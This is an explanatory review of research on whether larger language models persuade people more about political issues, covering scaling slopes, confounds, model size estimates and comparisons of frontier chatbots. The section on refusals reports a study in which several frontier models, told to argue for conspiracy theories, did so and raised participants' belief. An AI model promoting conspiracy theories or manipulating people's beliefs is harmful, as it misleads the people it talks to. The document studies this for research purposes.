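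Participants' own accounts point in the same direction. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, researchers asked 584 people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most cited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, tailored to what they had said, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Among 474 people whose belief had not fallen, common complaints included shallow answers and too little evidence. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these accounts are supporting evidence at most.

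One possible explanation is that models express more conviction than people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggested this after finding that two models were better at steering quiz-takers towards an answer than people paid to do it. The 2026 study with debaters tested the idea by counting words that signal certainty or doubt. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the humans, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. Larger models might also be better at tailoring arguments to the individual, though Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, and in the *Science* experiments giving models personal information about the user added only 0.43 pp.

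If larger models persuade better because they supply more facts, their advantage may apply only to opinions and not to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.85) but not with whether they acted (−0.16). Prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition.

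### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible and may apply to different ranges of size. A model must first be able to write a coherent argument for the intended side, and growing from 70 million to several billion parameters may help mostly by making it do so reliably. After that, models could still differ in how many relevant facts they can produce. A 200-word message has room for only so many claims, but in a conversation the model can add more with every reply. This could explain why the persuasiveness of static messages shows signs of leveling off, while that of conversations rises by a steady 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

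Task completion can't go above 3, but a model can always add another claim. Persuasion may still have a maximum. The researchers in the 2026 study with debaters give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. If every claim adds a little, more claims will keep helping, though by less each time. If what matters is finding the one argument that convinces a particular person, the gains will end once the model has covered the good arguments. If people take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case, the gains may end once the list looks long enough. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

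An experiment could separate the effects of competence and facts by using only models that reliably score 3 and telling each to make a fixed number of claims, say 5, 10 or 20, in replies of the same length. If larger models were still more persuasive, they would have to be doing something else better, such as choosing stronger facts. If the effect of size disappeared only when the number of claims was fixed, facts would explain it. If size made no difference even when these models could make as many claims as they liked, competence would be enough to explain the curve.

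An easier test is already possible for static messages, because Hackenburg and colleagues have published all 720 of them. Anyone could count the claims and check whether larger models made more, and whether, among messages that scored 3, those with more claims were more persuasive. The result would still be a correlation, but it would show whether the explanation for conversations also fits the experiment that led to the claim of a ceiling.

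## How much does size add when the model holds a conversation?

In the experiments that linked persuasion to the number of claims, published as a preprint in July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.59 percentage points to a conversation's persuasive effect, or 1.83 points when all the models have had the same post-training. They found strong evidence that size helps, but only weak evidence that it helps more in conversation than in static messages.

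The final article appeared in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract gives the same sample size, number of models and main percentages as the preprint, and adds that model size and personalisation "had smaller effects" than post-training and prompting.

### Three studies in the UK

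The team ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 adults in the UK. The article's total of 76,977 is the sum of the three, so anyone who joined two studies counts twice. The first study was mainly about size. The other two mostly tested training for persuasion, but they also included models without that training, which contribute to the estimate.

Each participant received one political issue at random, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model that tried to move them towards a particular side, and rated the same statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants earned their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. Because the team randomised the persuasion prompts, a model's measured effect is an average over good and bad strategies,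 not its best performance.

The scaling part of the first study used ten issues from polls by YouGov, a British polling company. The researchers chose issues with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to change, and balanced left-wing and right-wing positions. Later conversations used 697 more positions. Some came from YouGov's list of topics and GPT-4o wrote others, and the researchers removed any that were unclear or irrelevant.

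The models' training compute spans a 64,000-fold range, from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3-beta. The team tested 19 models but counts 17 base models, apparently because two pairs share the same pre-training. One pair is the two versions of GPT-4o, and the other is Alibaba's chat version of Qwen1.5-72B and a copy that the team post-trained itself.

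Twelve of the 19 models are chat-tuned. They come from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families (including Llama 3.1), and the team post-trained them all on the same 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Developers post-trained the other seven themselves: two Qwen1.5 chat models, GPT-3.5, the two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

The team calculated compute for the open models from their published numbers of parameters and training tokens. For the closed models, they used estimates from Epoch AI, except for GPT-4.5, where they relied on industry insiders who put its compute at about ten times GPT-4's. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a model by only 0.3 orders of magnitude on a logarithmic axis, which matters little across a range of 4.8 orders of magnitude. But the estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, at the top of the range, differ by a factor of 2.2, so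 modest errors could reverse their order.

### From conversations to a slope

In the first of three steps, the team estimated each model's persuasive effect separately in each study by comparing the people who talked to it with that study's control group. They adjusted for the opinions people gave beforehand, which made the estimates more precise because those opinions explain most of the variation in people's final answers. The static-message experiment did not collect opinions beforehand, so its analysis could adjust only for things like party and ideology.

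Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the rates differed somewhat between groups. If people who disliked being argued with left more often, the results would overstate how much the conversations persuaded people. The team repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and the main results held.

The second step was a meta-regression, which, like the analysis of static messages, fits a line through the estimated effects and gives more weight to the precise ones. Nineteen models produced 22 estimates because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 appeared in more than one study. The team used a robust version, which limits how far one unusual model can pull the line. The regression also lets each study have its own average level of persuasion. Otherwise, a study with more receptive participants and mostly large models would make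 size look more important than it is.

The meta-regression was Bayesian, so it estimated how probable each possible slope is, given the data and some initial assumptions. The published slope is the average of the possible slopes, weighted by their probability, and the 95% interval covers the middle 95% of that probability.

Third, the team checked whether a straight line is the right shape by fitting a second model, a generalised additive model, which can bend smoothly to follow the data. A flexible curve will always fit the data it was trained on at least as well as a line, because it can follow the noise. For a fair comparison, the team used leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well each model would predict an effect left out of the fit. They scored each prediction by the probability the model gave to the observed value.

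The flexible curve did not predict significantly better than the line, either for all models together or for the chat-tuned and developer post-trained models separately, so the team kept the line. They would also have kept it if the curve had been only slightly better, so this result is stronger evidence against a sharp bend than against a gentle one. Only three of the 22 estimates lie above 10²⁶ FLOP, two for GPT-4.5 and one for Grok-3, so the test has little power to detect flattening among the largest models.

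### Three estimates of the slope

The preprint reports the slope for all the models and for each type of post-training:

| Models | Estimates | Effective compute (FLOP) | Gain per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | 12 | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developer post-trained | 10 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

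The chat-tuned slope is the best estimate of the effect of size, because these models had identical post-training, so differences in post-training can't explain it. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, but the interval around the slope is narrow and far from zero. The fitted line rises 6.8 percentage points from the smallest chat-tuned model to the largest.

This slope still has a weakness because size and model family overlap. All the chat-tuned models below 7 × 10²³ FLOP are Qwen models, and all those above 1.3 × 10²⁴ are Llama models. If Meta's training text or design makes a model more persuasive at any size, part of the 1.83 pp is due to that and not to compute. The static-message study checked for this by giving each family its own average level, and its slope remained. The preprint describes no such adjustment for conversations.

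The chat-tuned models also stop at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the estimated compute of GPT-4o. Developers did their own post-training on all the larger models in the sample, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of size from that of post-training at the top of the range.

The slope for developer post-trained models is close to zero, but its interval is wide enough to include the pooled slope of 1.59 pp and, barely, the chat-tuned slope. These ten estimates can't show that size has stopped mattering, because they cover only two and a half orders of magnitude of compute and differences in post-training make the models harder to compare. Grok-3 had a smaller effect than GPT-4.5 (9.05 pp against 10.51 pp) despite having more than twice the estimated compute, and two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by more than 3 pp.

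The team also tested directly whether the two types of model have different slopes. The slope for developer post-trained models was 1.41 pp lower, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.76 pp lower, which is some evidence of a real difference. Returns may flatten at larger sizes, since the developer post-trained models are mostly the bigger ones. Alternatively, commercial post-training may bring smaller models closer to larger ones, or it may add differences unrelated to size. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because almost no models of the same size received both kinds of post-training.

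The team preregistered the pooled slope of 1.59 pp, so they didn't choose it after seeing the results. But it combines the other two groups, and the largest models all have commercial post-training. The slope therefore overstates the effect of size if that post-training makes models more persuasive than UltraChat does, and understates it if the post-training makes them less persuasive.

Official summaries of the research play down the role of size. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, calls the gains from size "modest" compared with those from training for persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) write in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that size "plays only a modest role". This is fair for a single tenfold increase in compute, which adds 1.83 pp, while choosing the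 most persuasive of several replies added 2.32 pp to the Llama models, but it is less fair across the whole range of open models, where size adds 6.8 pp, almost three times the gain from choosing replies.

All these slopes are based on opinions measured right after a conversation. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. The preprint gives this figure only for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether the extra persuasion from larger models lasts as long.

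### Does conversation reward size more than static text?

The team suggest in the preprint's discussion that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". The published slopes don't show whether this is true, because the static slope of 2.90 pp is per tenfold increase in parameters, while the conversational slopes are per tenfold increase in compute.

Converting the slope per tenfold parameters into a slope per tenfold compute requires knowing how much more text developers use to train larger models. If every model was trained on the same amount of text, the static slope stays at 2.90 pp. If the text grew in proportion to parameters, the slope halves to 1.45 pp, because compute then grows as the square of parameters. In general, if compute grows as parameters to the power k, the slope per tenfold compute is the slope per tenfold parameters divided by k.

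| Format and assumption | Gain per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Static messages, same text at every size (p = 1) | 2.90 pp | 1.50 to 4.31 |
| Static messages, p = 1.25 | 2.32 pp | 1.20 to 3.44 |
| Static messages, text grows with parameters (p = 2) | 1.45 pp | 0.75 to 2.15 |
| Conversations, chat-tuned models (measured) | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |

The conversational slope is steeper than the static one only if p is above about 1.6. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the preprint's parameter and compute figures for the ten chat-tuned models in the first study gives p of about 1.25. For the Qwen1.5 family, which appears in both experiments, p is about 1.1, because Alibaba trained every size on between 2.4 and 4 trillion tokens. At those values, the static slope is steeper. But the intervals overlap under every assumption, so the data are also consistent with equal slopes.

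The static slope would be shallower if GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have many more than the 300 billion parameters that the team assumed, because the same gain in persuasion would be spread over a wider range of sizes.

The evidence that size adds more in conversation looks stronger if static messages follow the flattening curve that fitted best in the earlier study. On that curve, going from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters adds less than 1 pp, while the straight line for conversations adds about 2.3 pp if p is 1.25. But the team tested for flattening differently in the two experiments. For static messages, they tried several specific curves, including three that level off at a ceiling. For conversations, they tried one flexible curve, which didn't fit significantly better than the straight line. The closest equivalent for static messages, letting the line bend, didn't significantly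 improve the fit either. The apparent contrast between a ceiling for messages and a steady rise for conversations may therefore come partly from the choice of test.

The experiments also differ in their participants and issues. The static messages went to Americans, on issues chosen because earlier messages had shifted opinion on them. The conversations were with people in the UK, on issues chosen for moderate support. The UK participants seem to have been harder to persuade. GPT-4o's static messages shifted them by about 7 pp, whereas the line from the American study implies 8.4 to 10.7 pp for a model with 300 billion parameters, depending on how one interprets its average. If the gain from size shrinks in the same proportion, the static slope in the UK would be about 1.9 to 2.5 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. The conversational slope, converted to parameters with p at 1.25, is 2.3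 pp. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o's size is unknown, but it suggests that size adds about as much to persuasiveness in conversation as in static messages.

The range of model sizes also differed. The smallest model in the static study had 70 million parameters and often wrote incoherent text, while the smallest in the conversations had 500 million. Including models that can barely write may make the slope of persuasiveness against size steeper, although the slope in the static study remained when the team left out the smallest model.

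Only two models were each tested on both static messages and conversations within a single study, which avoids most of these problems. Conversation beat a static message by 2.94 pp (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 pp (52%) with GPT-4.5, which has about 5.5 times the estimated compute. The advantage was 0.66 pp larger for the bigger model, as one would expect if size helps more in conversation. But the two comparisons come from different studies on different issues, OpenAI post-trained the models differently, and the preprint doesn't test whether the 0.66 pp is more than chance. A better test would have the 12 chat-tuned models do both tasks, on the same issues and with the same pool of participants.

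## What can distort a comparison of small and large models?

In the conversation experiments, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp among chat-tuned models but only 0.32 pp among developer post-trained ones. Size may have stopped helping at the frontier, but the lower figure could also come from a confound, which is something other than size that affects persuasion and differs between the small and large models in a study. A confound can make the effect of size look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether it makes the large or the small models more persuasive, and recruiting more participants doesn't remove it.

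### Post-training differs, even within one company

The clearest case is a pair of GPT-4o versions from August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same compute estimate for both, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and tested them side by side in their third study. The older version shifted opinions by 8.62 percentage points (pp) and the newer one by 11.76 pp, and a direct comparison put the gap at 3.50 pp. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 3.50 pp would take 3.50 ÷ 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases. That is about 160 times the compute, or roughly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, thirteen times the estimate for Grok-3. With the steeper slope for chat-tuned models, it would still take about 80 times the compute.

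The newer GPT-4o also beat two models that outsiders believe to be much larger. GPT-4.5 has about 5.5 times the estimated compute of GPT-4o, so the fitted line predicts a 1.2 pp lead for GPT-4.5, but it finished 1.25 pp behind. Grok-3 has about 12 times the estimated compute of GPT-4o, which predicts a 1.7 pp lead, but it finished 2.7 pp behind.

The comparison assumes that the two GPT-4o versions share the same pre-training, which OpenAI has not confirmed. A method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) could test this. Two models trained separately almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while models that share parameters do so on 30% to 55% of the questions both get wrong. By this test, each OpenAI release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 looks like a separately trained or heavily changed model, although the names suggest small updates. If OpenAI also gave the March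 2025 version of GPT-4o more pre-training, part of the 3.50 pp difference would come from compute rather than post-training.

Post-training can make the slope too steep if companies refine their largest models most, or too flat if they refine smaller models more. OpenAI seems to have done the latter in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model because experiments on a larger one would have taken too much time and compute. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Effective compute counts only pre-training, so it excludes this work.

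### How a real effect of size can disappear

Post-training can hide the effect of size. In an invented example, two companies each release a small and a large model. At both companies, ten times the compute makes a model 1.6 pp more persuasive, but company A's post-training makes its models 3.2 pp more persuasive than company B's models of the same size.

| Model | Effective compute | Persuasive effect |
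|---|---|---|
| A, small | 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.0 pp |
| A, large | 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 pp |
| B, small | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 pp |
| B, large | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.0 pp |

A line through all four points is flat. The smallest and largest models both score 8.0 pp, and the two in the middle average 8.0 pp. Someone who saw only the pooled slope would conclude that size makes no difference. This could easily happen with real models, because the 3.2 pp advantage that hides the effect of size is smaller than the gap between the two GPT-4o versions.

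If company B instead had post-training that was better by the same 3.2 pp, its models would score 12.8 and 14.4 pp. The pooled slope would be 3.2 pp per tenfold increase, twice the true figure.

The usual remedy is to give each company its own average level in the analysis and estimate the slope only from differences within companies. In the example, this recovers the 1.6 pp exactly. It requires at least two model sizes from each company and works only if a company post-trains all its models the same way. The GPT-4o pair shows that OpenAI doesn't, so adjusting for the company would not have corrected the slope for developer post-trained models.

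### Outsiders have to guess the size of closed models

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, describes three ways to work out training compute:

- **From the hardware.** Researchers multiply the number of chips by the training time, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that training achieves, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI trained one version of ImageGPT, an image model, for about 2,500 chip-days on chips that perform 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.
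- **From the model's design.** If the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, the approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives the answer.
- **From test scores.** Researchers fit curves that relate benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then find the amount of compute that matches the unknown model's scores.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its test scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates for GPT-4.5 vary more. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the 2.1 × 10²⁶ that Hackenburg and colleagues used. Their figure is based on an estimate for GPT-4 that Epoch AI places in its least certain category, where the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. Epoch AI says more is known about GPT-4.5's hardware and training time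 than about its FLOP, but even its hardware estimate ranges from 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Random errors in size flatten a slope. They place some models too far right on the graph and others too far left, which spreads the same differences in persuasion over a wider range of apparent sizes. If the errors are unrelated to the recorded model's true size, then approximately

measured slope = true slope × (1 − E / M)

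where M is the variance of the recorded sizes, in orders of magnitude, and E is the variance of the errors. For the ten estimates from developer post-trained models, M is about 0.73. Errors averaging a factor of 2.2 give an E of about 0.18, which would shrink the slope by a quarter. Correcting for this would raise the measured 0.32 pp to about 0.43 pp. Even if every size could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the corrected slope would be only about 0.65 pp. Errors in size therefore probably can't account for the whole gap to the chat-tuned slope of 1.83 pp.

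Errors in estimated model size can distort the comparison more when they all go in one direction. Overestimating the size of the largest models flattens the slope of persuasiveness against size, and underestimating it makes the slope steeper. The static-message study may have underestimated the largest models by assuming that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have 300 billion parameters.

Estimating a model's size from its test scores also makes the comparison circular. If better post-training raises both a model's test scores and its persuasiveness, the estimate will overstate the model's size, and a gain from post-training will look like a gain from size. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how test scores depend on compute, and the same caution applies to persuasion.

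Newer methods estimate a model's number of parameters from what it has memorized. Li asks 1,400 factual questions, many very obscure, reasoning that a model has to store arbitrary facts because it can't work them out. Among 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size, but an estimate for any one closed model could be about three times too high or too low. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's minimum size by testing how well it completes passages from famous books. Listed prices are a poor guide to size, since *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that they don't rise consistently with parameter counts.

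Neither method solves the problem for persuasion research. Models that decline to answer score lower on Li's questions. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. Persuasion in conversation also seems to depend on facts, so estimating size from factual knowledge could make size look like a better predictor of persuasion than it is.

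### Different measures of size give different rankings

This confound arises even when developers publish everything, as these four models from the conversation experiments show:

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
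| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama 3 8B has the fewest parameters but was trained on the most text, so its training took about as much compute as that of a Qwen model with four times as many parameters. If training on more text makes a model more persuasive, Llama 3 8B will be more persuasive than its parameter count predicts, which will flatten the slope of persuasiveness against parameter count. If the models with the most parameters were also trained on the most text, the slope will instead be too steep.

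Mixture-of-experts models make it even harder to choose a measure of size. They use only some of their parameters to process each token, so they have both a total count and a smaller active count. The static-message study used active parameters. But Li found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better among these models, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41% for active parameters. If persuasion depends on factual knowledge, total parameters may be the better measure for these models, though active parameters better indicate how much computation they use. Researchers can calculate the slope with each measure and report whether the conclusion changes.

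### Models may refuse or hold back

A persuasion experiment measures what a model does when asked to persuade, which may be less than it can do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four frontier models to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4%, argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Its participants' belief fell by 14 points on average.

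In an earlier study by the same team, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points. GPT-5.2 later lowered belief by about 14 points when the researchers had assigned it to raise belief. A graph of the two OpenAI models would show persuasiveness falling by 26 points, even though GPT-5.2 changed people's minds considerably. A measured effect can therefore fall while the underlying ability stays the same or rises.

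Costello and colleagues guard against this by having another AI model judge, from the first substantive reply, whether the model tried to persuade in the assigned direction. They then analyse all conversations and the compliant ones separately. Analysing only compliant conversations can undo the random assignment, because a model may comply mainly on milder theories or with people who are easier to persuade. In one study, they therefore kept only conversations in which the model had complied and would also have complied if told to argue the other side.

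Counting refusals doesn't detect a model that complies but argues less persuasively than it could. When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o sometimes still promoted the conspiracy theory, but those conversations had 64% of the usual effect. Training a model to avoid falsehoods might make it less persuasive in the same way. This may matter less for ordinary policy arguments, where telling the largest Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

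Refusals make persuasiveness appear to rise less steeply with size if the largest commercial models refuse most, but small models also refuse, which makes the rise look steeper. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already modified to refuse less, but it still refused an instruction to make a text more persuasive. They had to train it on conspiracy texts before it would comply.

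The main scaling studies show little sign of either problem. In their study of static messages, Hackenburg and colleagues removed refusals from the post-training data, and both closed models wrote every message requested. Frontier models still complied on mainstream issues over a year later. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) recorded no refusals in August 2025 when they told four models to argue about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants.

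### Prompts and reply length

A single prompt may suit some models better than others. If large models follow a complicated strategy more reliably, a study using only that strategy will find a steeper slope than one using a simple request. The conversation experiments randomly assigned one of eight prompts, so the slope depends less on any one of them. But averaging across prompts may hide how persuasive a model can be with its best prompt, and Chen and colleagues found that the best prompt differs between models. Estimating the slope separately for each prompt would show how much the choice of prompt affects it.

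Reply length and speed can together affect persuasiveness more than model size does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, frontier models wrote 294 words per reply when unrestricted. Limiting them to about 51 words and making them reply at a human pace cut their persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to cutting compute more than 400-fold. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from length alone.

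If larger models write more, the slope of persuasiveness against size will include the effect of length. This is a bias if a developer trained its larger model to give longer answers for reasons unrelated to size. But a larger model may also write more because it knows more, and adjusting for length would then remove part of the real effect. Fixing the length, as in the static-message study, reduces this confound but may also limit what larger models can do. Running conversations with and without a word limit would give the slope under each condition.

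### Size and release date

Newer models have often been larger, but they have also had better training data and methods. A slope fitted to old small models and new large ones will include some of this progress in the estimated effect of size. The static-message study had this problem to some extent, since its smallest models came from Pythia, its oldest family. Giving each family its own average level mostly corrects for this, because models in a family usually come out at about the same time.

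Li found that, among open models of the same size, scores on a test of graduate-level science reasoning rose with release date by about 2 percentage points a month, while scores on factual questions hardly changed. A newer model should therefore be more persuasive than an older one of equal size if persuasion depends mainly on reasoning well, but release date should matter less if persuasion depends on stored facts. Newer models are usually larger, but GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 and probably took less compute to train. Including such models in a study biases the slope downwards.

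### Few models at the top

When a comparison includes only a few frontier models, one unusual model can change the slope, though not in a predictable direction. The ten estimates for developer post-trained models cover only six different amounts of compute, and four of the ten are for GPT-4o. None lies between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3 is at the high end of the compute range, where a point has the most influence on a fitted line. In an unweighted fit, an effect 3 pp higher for Grok-3 would raise the slope by about 0.5 pp, which is more than the measured slope of 0.32 pp.

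Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, most of them language models. Testing more of them would make the estimate more precise, but it would separate the effect of size from that of post-training only if the same company supplied several sizes with the same post-training.

### What uniform chat-tuning fixes

Chat-tuning every model in the same way removes differences in post-training and avoids most of the other confounds. The 12 chat-tuned models are open, so their sizes are known. They don't inherit the refusals that developers add in post-training. They all came out between February and July 2024, so release date should have little effect.

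The same training may not help models of all sizes equally. A set of 100,000 conversations might bring out more of a large model's ability than a small one's, or the reverse. The pilot for the static-message study couldn't detect this because it tested only one size of model. Reply length can still vary with model size, too.

The most serious remaining problem is that the smaller chat-tuned models are Qwen and the larger ones are Llama. By a rough calculation from the recorded amounts of compute, a simple fitted slope rises by about 0.3 pp for every 1 pp by which a Llama model out-persuades a Qwen model with the same compute. To produce the entire slope, Llama's advantage would have to be about 5.6 pp, which is more than the gap between the two GPT-4o versions. If the advantage were 2 pp, the true slope would still be about 1.2 pp. Differences between the families may therefore have exaggerated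 the effect of size, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

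## Are newer frontier models more persuasive than older ones?

Newer frontier models are probably somewhat more persuasive than older ones. A rough calculation from the best recent data puts the gain from one release to the next at about 2 percentage points (pp), but the interval includes zero. Chat-tuning isolates the effect of size, but companies change many things at once between releases of the products most people use, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from size.

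### What size alone should add over time

A new model may differ from its predecessor in size, training text and post-training, and it may also have gained web search or the ability to reason before it replies. Comparing old and new models measures the combined effect of these changes. That effect can be large even when size doesn't increase, as it was between the two versions of GPT-4o.

In the UK conversation experiments, the estimated slope was 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in training compute, or 1.83 pp for chat-tuned models. Kearns reports that frontier developers increase training compute tenfold every 1.2 years. If that continues, growth in compute alone should add about 1.3 pp a year, or about 1.5 pp using the chat-tuned slope. Companies often release models only a few months apart, so it should add less than 1 pp from one release to the next, a difference too small for most experiments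 to detect.

### Seven models and a campaign video

Chen and colleagues compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people recruited online. All seven models date from 2025, so they are now about a year old or more.

In August 2025, the team randomly assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues, tuition or the minimum wage. A chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The chatbot was Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, and the typical conversation had seven turns. The control group saw an unrelated video or a blank page. On the tuition issue, another group watched a 43-second video of a human advocate arguing for the policy.

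Participants then rated their agreement on a five-point scale. The team mainly report the change in the share of people who took the model's side. This share changes when someone moves from neutral to mild support but, unlike average opinion, stays the same when someone moves from mild to strong support. The team also give average shifts on the five-point scale, which can be converted to the usual 0 to 100 scale by multiplying by 25.

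On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots' lead looks smaller in the average shifts, which were 14.2 pp for the chatbots and 10.4 pp for the video.

On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the team used a result from their own earlier study, in which a campaign ad moved 9.7% of people to the other side. They reweighted this figure to match the new participants, which cut it to 5.9%, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots. Without the reweighting, the chatbots still lead, but by 3.9 points (with an interval of about 0.5 to 7.3) instead of 7.7.

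A chat that can last more than eight minutes also has an advantage over a 43-second video. In the UK experiments, a conversation persuaded people 2.9 to 3.6 pp more than a short text from the same model, which is close to the chatbots' 3.8 pp lead over the tuition video. The format could therefore account for much of that lead, although frontier models also beat expert human persuaders in a 2026 contest where both sides used text chat.

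In November 2025, the team ran a second experiment with 6,157 people. They kept Grok 4 and replaced the other models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's starting position, so on each issue some chatbots argued for the policy and others against it. There was no human group.

The table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of people on the side the model argued for, with the average shift on the 0 to 100 scale in brackets.

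| Company | August, tuition | August, minimum wage | November, both issues and sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 22.4 (15.9) | 15.9 (14.5) | 18.7 (14.4) |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 19.0 (14.2) | 11.7 (13.0) | 15.6 (14.1) |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 20.9 (14.0) | 14.1 (13.0) | 14.7 (13.0) |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 18.8 (12.8) | 12.7 (11.5) | 11.8 (10.3) |

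Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least. The result for Grok is solid, since in November it came last on both issues and both sides on every measure. The evidence for Claude's lead is weaker. Its average shift in November was only 0.3 pp larger than GPT-5's, and GPT-5 did better in two of the four combinations of issue and side. Claude's lead came mostly from persuading opponents of the tuition policy, where it shifted opinion by 24 pp, compared with 19 pp for the next best model, Gemini 3.

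### The information prompt helped Claude and hurt GPT

Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The other half received the information prompt, which had worked best in the UK experiments. The choice of prompt changed the ranking. These are the November results, as the rise in the share of people on the model's side:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
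| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 had shown the same pattern in August, when the information prompt cut its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. OpenAI therefore ranks in the middle overall because the ranking averages two very different results. If each model had used its better prompt, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have tied in November.

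Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage for the information prompt, which seems to contradict the UK result, but their finding depends on the measure. The information prompt produced a larger average shift in opinion on both issues in both experiments, by 0.1 to 1.6 pp. These differences are smaller than the 2.26 pp gain in the UK and could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction.

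To find out why the models differed, the team had one OpenAI model propose persuasion strategies from sample conversations and another rate 4,790 conversations on the ten resulting strategies. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Conversations with more calls to action, such as suggestions to sign a petition or phone a representative, were much more persuasive, and GPT-5 with the plain prompt made the most such suggestions.

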